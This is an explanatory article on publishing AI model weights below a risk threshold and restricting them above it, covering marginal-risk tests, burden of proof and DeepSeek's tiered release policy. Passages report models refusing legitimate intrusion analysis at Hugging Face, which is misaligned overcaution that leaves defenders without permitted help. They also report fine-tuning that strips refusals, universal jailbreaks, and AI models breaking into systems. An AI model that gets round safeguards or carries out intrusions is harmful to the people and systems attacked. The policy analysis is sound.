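# Capability-conditioned openness: publishing AI model weights below a risk threshold and restricting them above it

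## The two concerns and the proposed compromise

Conditional openness is a proposed rule about which artificial intelligence (AI) models a developer may publish for anyone to download. By default, the developer may publish a model that falls below some threshold of capability or added risk. A model above the threshold stays on the developer's servers, where people can use it. The proposal is meant to settle a dispute that goes back at least to 2019. Some people want powerful AI to be freely available so that a handful of companies do not control it. Others fear that this would help criminals and terrorists break into computer networks or build weapons.

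### Weights, and what happens when a developer publishes them

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Whoever has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Training is the expensive part. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time, at 10 to 100 million dollars, and cited projections in the billions. The finished weights usually fitted in a file of less than 256 gigabytes, which a portable drive can hold.

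Some companies keep that file private and sell hosted access. Customers use the model through a website or send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), and it runs on machines the company controls. The company can monitor requests, filter answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. Other companies put the file online, which makes the model open-weight. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the consequences in July 2024. Users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, and the developer can no longer see or moderate what they do with it. Users can also run it on their own or rented computers without sending the developer any data, which matters a good deal to a hospital or a bank.

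Customising often means fine-tuning, a further and much cheaper round of training on new examples. A user might fine-tune a model on text in a language that the original training data neglected. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove this safeguard. Seger and colleagues thought that one graduate course in machine learning would teach a person enough to do the fine-tuning. Some safeguards are even easier to remove. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code.

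An open-weight model differs from an open-source one, because open source in the full sense also requires publishing the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many developers of "open" models withhold these. A developer cannot recall published weights, because it cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded and can pass on.

### The competition case and the misuse case

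The argument for publishing is mostly about who holds power over the technology. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and if all of them offer only hosted access, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules. Once the weights are public, any firm with enough computers can sell the same model or an improved version. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, predicts competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. It calls for businesses to use cheap specialised models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for frontier problems. A customer who holds the weights can also keep its own data, adapt the model to its needs and avoid lock-in to one supplier. Running costs can be lower too. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2,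 an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, rivalled leading American models at multi-step tasks for roughly half the running cost. The concern is also political, because a market with a few closed providers concentrates power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the dangers, in which dominant firms shape the rules that keep newcomers out.

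The argument for restricting the most capable models starts from the same facts about weights. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, or help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, publishing it gives that help to anyone with the hardware. They can remove its refusals, and nobody can switch it off. The most concrete evidence is about hacking. The security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model. Z.ai had delayed the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Safeguards may also be weak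 before anyone removes them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. On biology, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, from widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

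Hosted access does not guarantee protection against any of this. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. But a provider can patch a hosted model once it learns of the problem, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* centres its comparison of open-weight and hosted models on this difference.

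Much of the disagreement is about whether wide availability helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories of the July letter think defenders need models as good as those the attackers have. An incident in July 2026 supports their view. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's closed models. Those models refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one, so the staff turned to a version of GLM-5.2. Seger and colleagues had argued in 2023 that wide availability would come to favour attackers as models improved. Publishing the code of ordinary software lets volunteers find and fix bugs, but flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and a malicious user has good reason not to install the fix.

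The evidence so far is inconclusive. Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic restricted that April, had been released with open weights. GLM-5.3 had by then reached similar ability, and more than a month after its release he saw little public sign of harm. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. A month or two is a short trial, and the burst of disclosures may mean that defenders are finding the flaws first.

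Companies on both sides have a financial stake in the debate. Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Nvidia, which signed the letter, gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, did not sign. However, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies and noted that OpenAI, which also sells hosted access, joined them later. Commercial interest therefore does not predict every company's position.

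A compromise is conceivable because each side concedes so much. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, opposes a ban on open-weight models, and asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. These concessions don't commit either side to a threshold for publishing weights, but they do suggest that the disagreement is about a fairly small group of the most capable models.

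### Where the middle position came from

In 2019 OpenAI thought people might use its text generator, GPT-2, to mass-produce fake news. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied the risks along the way. This was an early example of staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. It was a crude safety measure. The smaller versions produced less convincing fake news because they were worse at writing in general, and OpenAI eventually published the largest version too.

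Researchers had mostly asked which pieces of information about a model to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this approach leaves users either unable to run the model at all or able to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last bit of code needed to generate text, because its output was often offensive. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot. Shevlane suggested letting people use a model while withholding the information needed to rebuild it, as OpenAI had begun to do with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering or copying the model.

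The obvious objection to offering access to a model without publishing it is that this gives power to the companies that control access. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what others do, and that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. The first point is a fair one about what "democratising" AI means, but the second depends on institutions that did not exist at the time.

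Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted through a simple interface, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder, and Solaiman described the central tension as between concentrating power and limiting risk. Restrictions at the intermediate levels can fail. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing its weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

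Later that year Seger and colleagues tied the level of access to what a model can do. They accepted that openness had done far more good than harm in software and in AI up to that point. But they expected that some highly capable models would soon carry a risk of extreme harm that outweighed the benefits of publishing them, and recommended that developers not publish those models, "at least initially". Better defences might make such a model safe to publish later. They also asked developers to consider how a hostile user might modify a model when assessing it, and to look for safer ways of getting the same benefits, such as special access for researchers and auditors. They wrote of "highly capable" rather than "frontier" models because a model can remain as dangerous as before after newer ones overtake it.

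Most of the elements of conditional openness already existed by then. Özcan and colleagues proposed release tiers tied to demonstrated safety in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, briefly posted a policy with its own conditions in December 2026, as 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### The settlement as an argument

Stated as an argument, conditional openness has five premises:

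1. Below some level of capability, publishing a model's weights adds little risk of catastrophe.
2. Developers or outside testers can establish, before release, where a model stands relative to that level.
3. Someone whom the parties trust can set the level and check that developers comply.
4. Enough of the benefit to competition survives when models above the level stay closed.
5. The rule keeps working as capabilities rise and as other developers publish models of their own.

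The conclusion is that developers should be free to publish model weights below the risk threshold and should not publish them above it. The argument needs all five premises, which the following sections test.

The claim that weaker models are safe to publish depends largely on how much risk their release adds. Few people in the dispute would deny the claim for models far behind the frontier. But the added risk, which NTIA and others call marginal risk, depends on what people could already do without the release, and two people who agree about a model's abilities can still disagree about that. A presumption of release would cover no models if there were no capability level below which release added little risk.

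A provider that underestimates what a hosted model can do can later withdraw it, but a developer cannot recall published weights. Testing before an open release therefore has to be reliable, and it has to account for what the model could do after others fine-tune it. NTIA noted that most research on model capabilities uses models that are already released, so the evidence for withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

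Even an accurate test settles little if the people applying it have a stake in the result. A company that sells hosted access gains when someone declares a rival's free model too dangerous to publish, while a company whose business depends on open release gains when someone declares a model safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues observe that, without a common authority, one developer can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

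Whether competition survives depends on where power lies in the AI industry. Seger and colleagues found that open release spreads control over applications much more than control over frontier development, where computing power, data and skilled people remain concentrated. Restricting the most capable models may therefore harm competition less than open-weight advocates fear, since publishing them would not have let many newcomers train rivals. But it also leaves the most valuable systems with the companies whose power those advocates want to reduce.

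The compromise becomes harder to sustain over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If a comparable open-weight model will appear elsewhere within half a year, withholding a model's weights gives defenders time to patch software but doesn't stop the capability from spreading. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because as models improve, it will restrict more and more of those that businesses want to use.

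## What the threshold measures, and who bears the burden of proof

Conditional openness presumes release below a threshold, so what the threshold measures affects which models are released. Developers, researchers and lawmakers have used four different measures, and the same model can fall below the threshold on one and above it on another. People also disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear.

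### Four ways to draw the line

A fixed threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability. Someone chooses a test, such as how far a model gets through a simulated attack on a company network, and a score on it. The developer may publish a model that scores lower and must withhold one that reaches the score, whatever other models can do. OpenAI defines its "High" level for hacking ability this way, without comparison to other models. Reaching that level triggers extra safeguards but doesn't by itself determine whether OpenAI may publish weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that one way for a model to reach the level is to automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

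The right threshold may be lower for open weights than for hosted access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint project of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that a provider's monitoring and filters reduce the risk of a hosted model. Publishing the weights removes that protection, so a capability that is tolerable behind an API can be too dangerous in an open-weight model.

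A reference threshold is the level that some other model has reached. A developer might compare its candidate with the best open-weight model and publish without further review only if the candidate is weaker. This threshold rises whenever the comparison model improves. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the policy that DeepSeek briefly posted in December 2026 works partly like this. In each area of risk, DeepSeek compares a candidate with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models, and the release requirements become stricter as the candidate passes each one.

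A marginal-risk test measures how much harm the release would add beyond what people could do anyway. The developer may publish if the added harm is below a level someone has judged acceptable. Of the four measures, only this one is about harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a capability score is a proxy, because it leaves out the likelihood and severity of harm. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking is closer to a marginal-risk test than OpenAI's, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

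A training-compute proxy counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, without testing what the model can do, and several laws and bills exempt models below a specified count. The count stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

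Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then add up the results. A new model could increase any of the three quantities.

The marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With search engines alone, 1% of attempts would succeed, for an expected harm of $10 million. With the best existing open-weight models, 2% succeed, for $20 million. Publishing a new model would raise the rate to 2.5%, for $25 million. The marginal risk is $15 million if the baseline is search engines, but $5 million if it is existing open models.

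The developer could also offer the new model as a hosted service. If the service's safeguards stopped some of the extra misuse, so that 2.2% of attempts succeeded, publishing the weights would add $3 million. This comparison isolates the effect of publishing, which helps a developer choose between the two kinds of release, but it leaves out any harm the hosted version would do. The comparison with search engines includes all the harm AI has added, but much of that harm will happen whatever this developer decides.

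In 2024, NTIA applied all three comparisons at once. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made it greater than it would be with hosted models, greater than with other technology, and greater than with the weights already in circulation. Risks judged this way will often look small. But NTIA did not regard a low marginal risk as permission to publish. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

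The result of a marginal-risk test also depends on the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models now available. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, Anthropic began its assessments from a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft took account of currently available open-weight models. With a 2023 baseline, the test works much like a fixed threshold, since a rival's release cannot change the result. With a current baseline, it works like a reference threshold, and the level of risk it permits can gradually rise.

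OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, illustrates the problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier hosted model and about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Compared with those models, the release added little. But the best models on the test scored within five points of the estimated score of a human expert, so the release would probably seem to add much more if the baseline were a novice without AI. OpenAI's own researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

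Percentages can mislead as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For cybercrime, the total damage is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 1% increase would add $5 billion in damage on the central estimate, but only $166 million counting just the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2024.

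The most important number in the dispute over open weights is how much publishing them increases harm, and it has the least evidence behind it. Anterola and colleagues multiply AI-enabled harm by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for public hosted access, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher for open weights. If it were 1.5 for open weights, publishing would increase the harm from the model by half compared with public hosted access. But the values in the paper are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any figure for a threshold. Marginal risk is the right thing to test, but at present nobody can estimate it precisely enough to decide a close case.

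### The framework behind the marginal-risk test

The idea of judging open models by their marginal risk owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought that researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about open models because they were answering different questions. They adapted a method from computer security called threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

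1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, for example, because a lone hacker writing phishing emails and a state searching for software flaws need different help.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before they had AI.
3. Describe the existing defences, which include technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
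4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, in which case the model adds less than it seems to. The comparison can also be with a hosted model, but then the analyst has to check how well the hosted model's safeguards work.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against whatever risk is new, including with the help of open models.
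6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They said these six did not establish an increase in risk on their own, but did not say they were wrong. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described an MIT study as a cautionary tale because it left out the comparison with hosted models and web search.

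The researchers reached different conclusions about their two examples. The first was the use of AI to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems before an attack. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk to be low. The second was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs could already produce it, but open models let users fine-tune a model on a particular person and share the result with people who had no technical skill, so the marginal risk was considerable. Restricting the underlying models would not have helped much because they were already in circulation and some could run on a phone. The researchers therefore favoured action against the fine-tuned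 models and the images.

The low rating for hacking depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 an open-weight model could complete some simulated multi-stage attacks, and that balance was openly disputed. The framework can accommodate this change because readers can see which assumption to revisit, but the 2024 rating is not a finding about current models.

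Kapoor and colleagues also said that their framework was not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk or account for what is lost by withholding a model, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. To turn it into a threshold, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most of the later criticism concerns what companies did when they adopted the idea for their own policies.

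*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, makes a blunt version of that criticism. It imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that the danger does not become acceptable when the staff learn that another laboratory is equally careless. A commenter replied with a calculation about AI that could kill everyone, in which each developer has an 80% chance of building such a system and the first one built has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds about three percentage points. The commenter meant to correct the post's claim that each of a few developers contributes a large share of the total, and the author accepted that the claim was too simple. But the calculation also supports the author's main complaint, because every developer after the second can truthfully report a small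 marginal risk in a situation that nobody should accept.

The main argument for keeping the comparison is proportionality. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that attention to marginal risk helps match an intervention to the risk a release adds. Without any baseline, a regulator could ban a model for providing information already available in a library book. This is a good reason to compare a model with books and search engines, but a weaker reason to compare it with a rival's dangerous model, since the regulator might have been able to stop both releases.

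Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure and object only to using competitors' models as the baseline, which at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks did in some form. The usual justification is that an attacker who already has one dangerous model gains nothing from a second. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and get no extra benefit from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They write about companies relaxing the safeguards on their own models, but the conditions apply equally to publishing weights.

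### The same line in two situations

A fixed threshold and a reference threshold can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a test of hacking ability runs from 0 to 100, and experts consider an open-weight model dangerous if it scores 75 or more. The reference rule permits the release of a model that scores lower than the best open-weight model, and requires a review if it scores the same or higher.

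| | Best open model scores 60, candidate scores 70 | Best open model scores 78, candidate scores 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Release | Withhold |
| Reference threshold | Review | Release |

Suppose the best open model scores 60 and a new model scores 70, which is still below the level that worries the experts. This supports the fixed rule, since withholding the model would deprive businesses and researchers of a useful tool when nobody has identified a danger. But there is also a case for the reference rule, because no defender has yet had to cope with a freely available model this strong, and the experts may have set the danger line too high. A review takes some time and can still end in release.

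The case for the reference rule is that when the best open model scores 78, withholding one that scores 76 takes very little away from attackers, who can already download the better model. The developer also loses customers to the rival that published first, and users lose a choice of supplier. The case for the fixed rule is that a model scoring 76 is still dangerous. It might run on a laptop when the stronger one needs a rack of expensive chips, or it might be better at one stage of an attack where the other usually fails. Under the reference rule, one reckless release can also lift the restriction for everyone, which gives developers who want to publish less reason to object to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a related danger, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

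A marginal-risk test would not always give the same result as either rule. In the 60-and-70 case, the result would depend on whether the extra ten points let attackers do anything they could not do before. In the 78-and-76 case, the test would probably favour release unless the weaker model were cheaper to run or complemented the stronger one. A training-compute proxy would not use the scores.

Experience could also show that 75 was the wrong threshold. If a model scoring 78 had been available for a year and defenders had coped well, that would be evidence for raising the threshold, and a better reason to do so than the mere fact that someone else had crossed it. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their assessment, so the same capability can be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable in a less defended one. They also base the amount of testing on how a candidate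 compares with the closed frontier, but suspend release whenever a model crosses one of their red lines. On that approach, the 76-point model would stay closed if 75 were a red line.

### Models that are dangerous in one domain

The example assumed a test of hacking ability. A threshold on a general benchmark, which averages performance over many subjects, can put a specialised model on the wrong side. On a benchmark with ten equally weighted subjects, a model that scores 95 in virology and 50 in everything else averages 54.5, well below a model that scores 70 throughout. The virology model would appear safer to publish, although it may be much more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

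Tse and colleagues recommend particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which determine whether an attacker can cause the harm at all. If planning an experiment is easy to learn from books but diagnosing why it failed is not, a regulator can learn far more from a model's skill at diagnosis than from its average score in biology. DeepSeek's policy avoids the worst of this averaging problem by assigning a separate tier in each area of risk.

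Measures of size have the same weakness. In the United States, the official definition of a powerful "dual-use" model required at least ten billion parameters, or individual weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that people use models well below that size to make sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented. A threshold based on training compute would probably miss many of the same models, since small models generally take less computation to train. It would also tend to miss a modest model trained mainly on biological data.

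A compute count can also flag a model that is less dangerous than its size suggests. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting models strongly resist later attempts to fine-tune the dangerous knowledge back in, without performing worse on unrelated tasks. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help a would-be poisoner. A user can still give a filtered model the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. A compute count works best as an easy way to decide which models to test, provided that specialised models can be selected for testing some other way.

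### Who has to prove what

A threshold can settle whether to publish a model's weights only once someone knows which side of it the model is on. When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on the default and on how much proof is needed to overturn that default. Courts separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and the same distinction is useful here. A developer might have to test its model and hand over the results without having to prove that the model is safe.

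*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for openness as the default. It opposes what it describes as an emerging consensus among companies to publish models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless the models pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Governments should judge what is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against benefits, the commentary says. They should consider the confidence behind estimates of probability and severity as well as the estimates themselves, and base any restriction on evidence that meets "a minimum threshold of confidence".

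The commentary gives two main reasons. One is that developers are not the only ones who can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can patch software, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can control what they supply. The other is that unnecessary restrictions would do harm too. If frontier AI becomes essential, workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent it from a few companies. Users had already shared more than 300,000 modified versions of the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, and the commentary treats that experimentation as a benefit that restrictions would put at risk. Kapoor and colleagues assign the burden of proof similarly. They wanted policymakers to consider further intervention after research had reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk.

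Some of the commentary's evidence is out of date. In August 2025 it could describe the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as negligible, but that is hard to maintain for hacking after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The commentary's principle does not depend on this claim, and by its own standard, strong evidence of danger would justify a restriction.

The precautionary reply is that wrongly publishing a model is worse than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. The commentary itself concedes that recall may be impossible. NTIA also warned that proof of harm may come too late if regulators must wait for it. *Policy Approaches* quotes a standard from Anthony Barrett, who submitted a comment to NTIA. Under this standard, developers would first offer hosted or otherwise controlled access for long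 enough to see whether substantial harm emerged, and would publish the weights only after establishing "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". Özcan and colleagues likewise base release on demonstrated safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

The amount of proof required should depend on how bad the worst plausible outcome is, which neither side's general rule makes explicit. Suppose six months of hosted use would reveal whether a model is dangerous, but the delay would cost users $1 billion in lost benefits. If a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage once published, immediate release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 2%. A rule requiring regulators to show that danger is more likely than not would allow release at a 10% chance, with an expected loss of $5 billion to save $1 billion. If the possible damage were only $1.5 billion,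 immediate release would be worthwhile up to a chance of about 67%, and requiring near-certain safety would be far too strict.

The calculation also weakens the argument about confidence, because low confidence in an estimate does not make the danger smaller. If experts think the chance of disaster is equally likely to be zero or 10%, they should act as if it were 5%. For a model that could do $50 billion of damage, a 5% chance is enough to justify waiting, provided they will learn something in the meantime.

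But that condition can fail, as defenders of openness rightly point out. No test can prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for a model. If "sufficient confidence" has no definition, a temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Withholding a model may also be harder to reverse than it appears, because customers who build their businesses around a hosted service will find it expensive to leave. A precautionary rule needs to specify in advance which tests, or how many months of hosted use without serious harm, would be enough for release.

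The two positions are closer on testing than on whether openness should be the default. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. The developer would have to produce evidence, but anyone who wanted a restriction would still have to make the case for it. DeepSeek's policy shifts that burden towards the developer as capability rises. As 刘 reports, a model weaker than the best open-weight one needs only to pass the applicable safety evaluation, while for a model that matches the hosted frontier, the evaluation must show enough distance between the remaining risk and the company's red line. The size of this safety margin determines who gets the benefit of the doubt. If a model scores 70 against a danger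 line of 75, and the test could be wrong by eight points either way, its true level could be anywhere from 62 to 78. A default of openness would favour release, since nobody has shown with confidence that the model is over the line. A precautionary rule would keep it closed until better testing brought the top of the range below 75.

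## Release rules proposed by developers and researchers

DeepSeek's release policy combines a reference threshold with a safety margin. The company posted it on 3 December 2026 as a 12-page summary covering both hosted access and open weights. Each kind of release needs its own approval, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website does not automatically qualify for download. In the same document, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to publishing weights, arguing that open release speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect a model's behaviour and gives defenders a tool they can run on their own machines.

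### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek grades each model separately in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) reports that in each area, evaluators must establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 explains that DeepSeek asks about tendencies because a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to differs from one that does so readily. This distinction matters less for open weights, because someone who downloads a model that isn't inclined to deceive can fine-tune it to do so.

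The model's standing against the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models then puts it in one of three tiers for that area:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the standard safety evaluation.
- L2: The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the hosted frontier. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which estimates how close the remaining risk comes to a level the company regards as intolerable. It must also test the model without service-level safeguards, apply measures to reduce the risk, consider a staged release and obtain approval from an internal ethics committee.
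- L3: The model matches or exceeds the hosted frontier. The weights stay closed unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek documents it. The committee must approve this release too.

To illustrate the grading, suppose each of the four areas has a test scored from 0 to 100, and one open-weight model is the strongest in all four.

| Risk area | Best open model | Hosted frontier | Candidate | Tier |
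|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 80 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |

The candidate is in L2 for cyberattacks, although its average across the four areas (56.25) is below the open model's 57.5. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek would have to estimate how close the model is to the red line for cyberattacks, reduce the risk where it can, and persuade the committee. If the remaining risk were unacceptable, the company could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

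If further training raised the candidate's biology score from 50 to 76, one point above the hosted frontier, that result alone would put the model in L3, and the decision would depend on where the red line is. A red line at 90 would leave a margin of 14 points, but one at 78 would leave only two, which is probably less than the error in the test. DeepSeek sets no such numerical limits. Its red lines refer to categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and according to ChinaTechNews the company relies on expert judgment to decide how close a model is. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the same results leave a sufficient margin.

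The L1 tier has the same weakness as any reference threshold. If another developer published a model above the red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and need no red-line analysis, even if it was also above the line. DeepSeek has committed not to publish a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, so it might still stop the release, but only if the standard evaluation detected the problem.

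The boundary between L2 and L3 moves as well. If the hosted frontier in biology rose from 75 to 85 over six months, the model that scored 76 would drop from L3 to L2 when DeepSeek graded it again. It would need the committee's approval but would no longer need a documented safety margin, even though neither the model nor the world's defences against pathogens had changed. A rule that relied on red lines throughout would avoid this, but it would require more analysis of models that probably pose little danger.

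### What DeepSeek tests and records

DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release, whatever its tier, without the filters that run on its own servers. But any refusals trained into the weights remain. A full safeguards-off test would remove those too. Otherwise, evaluators may record a refusal where a hostile user who had removed them would get an answer.

DeepSeek's risk estimate for each identified harm records its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk, as 程茜 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Tracking the cumulative contribution could expose a problem that is hard to see from marginal risk alone. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, and each of five successive releases raises their success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Each release adds two successful attacks a year, which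 may look negligible, but together they add ten. Recording the total partly answers the complaint that every developer can truthfully report a small addition to a large danger. It would be a better answer if DeepSeek had to stop releasing weights once the total reached a set limit. The tiers depend on comparisons of capability, and without a numerical limit the company can record a growing total and keep releasing weights.

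For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after release. One candidate is removing dangerous material from the training data, since this affects what the weights contain. DeepSeek also lists licence terms and acceptable-use rules among its measures for open weights, but these offer much weaker protection. It releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for almost anything. Even a strict licence can fail, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this. After release, DeepSeek monitors public reports and research about the model and accepts reports of problems, which may help it with the next model.

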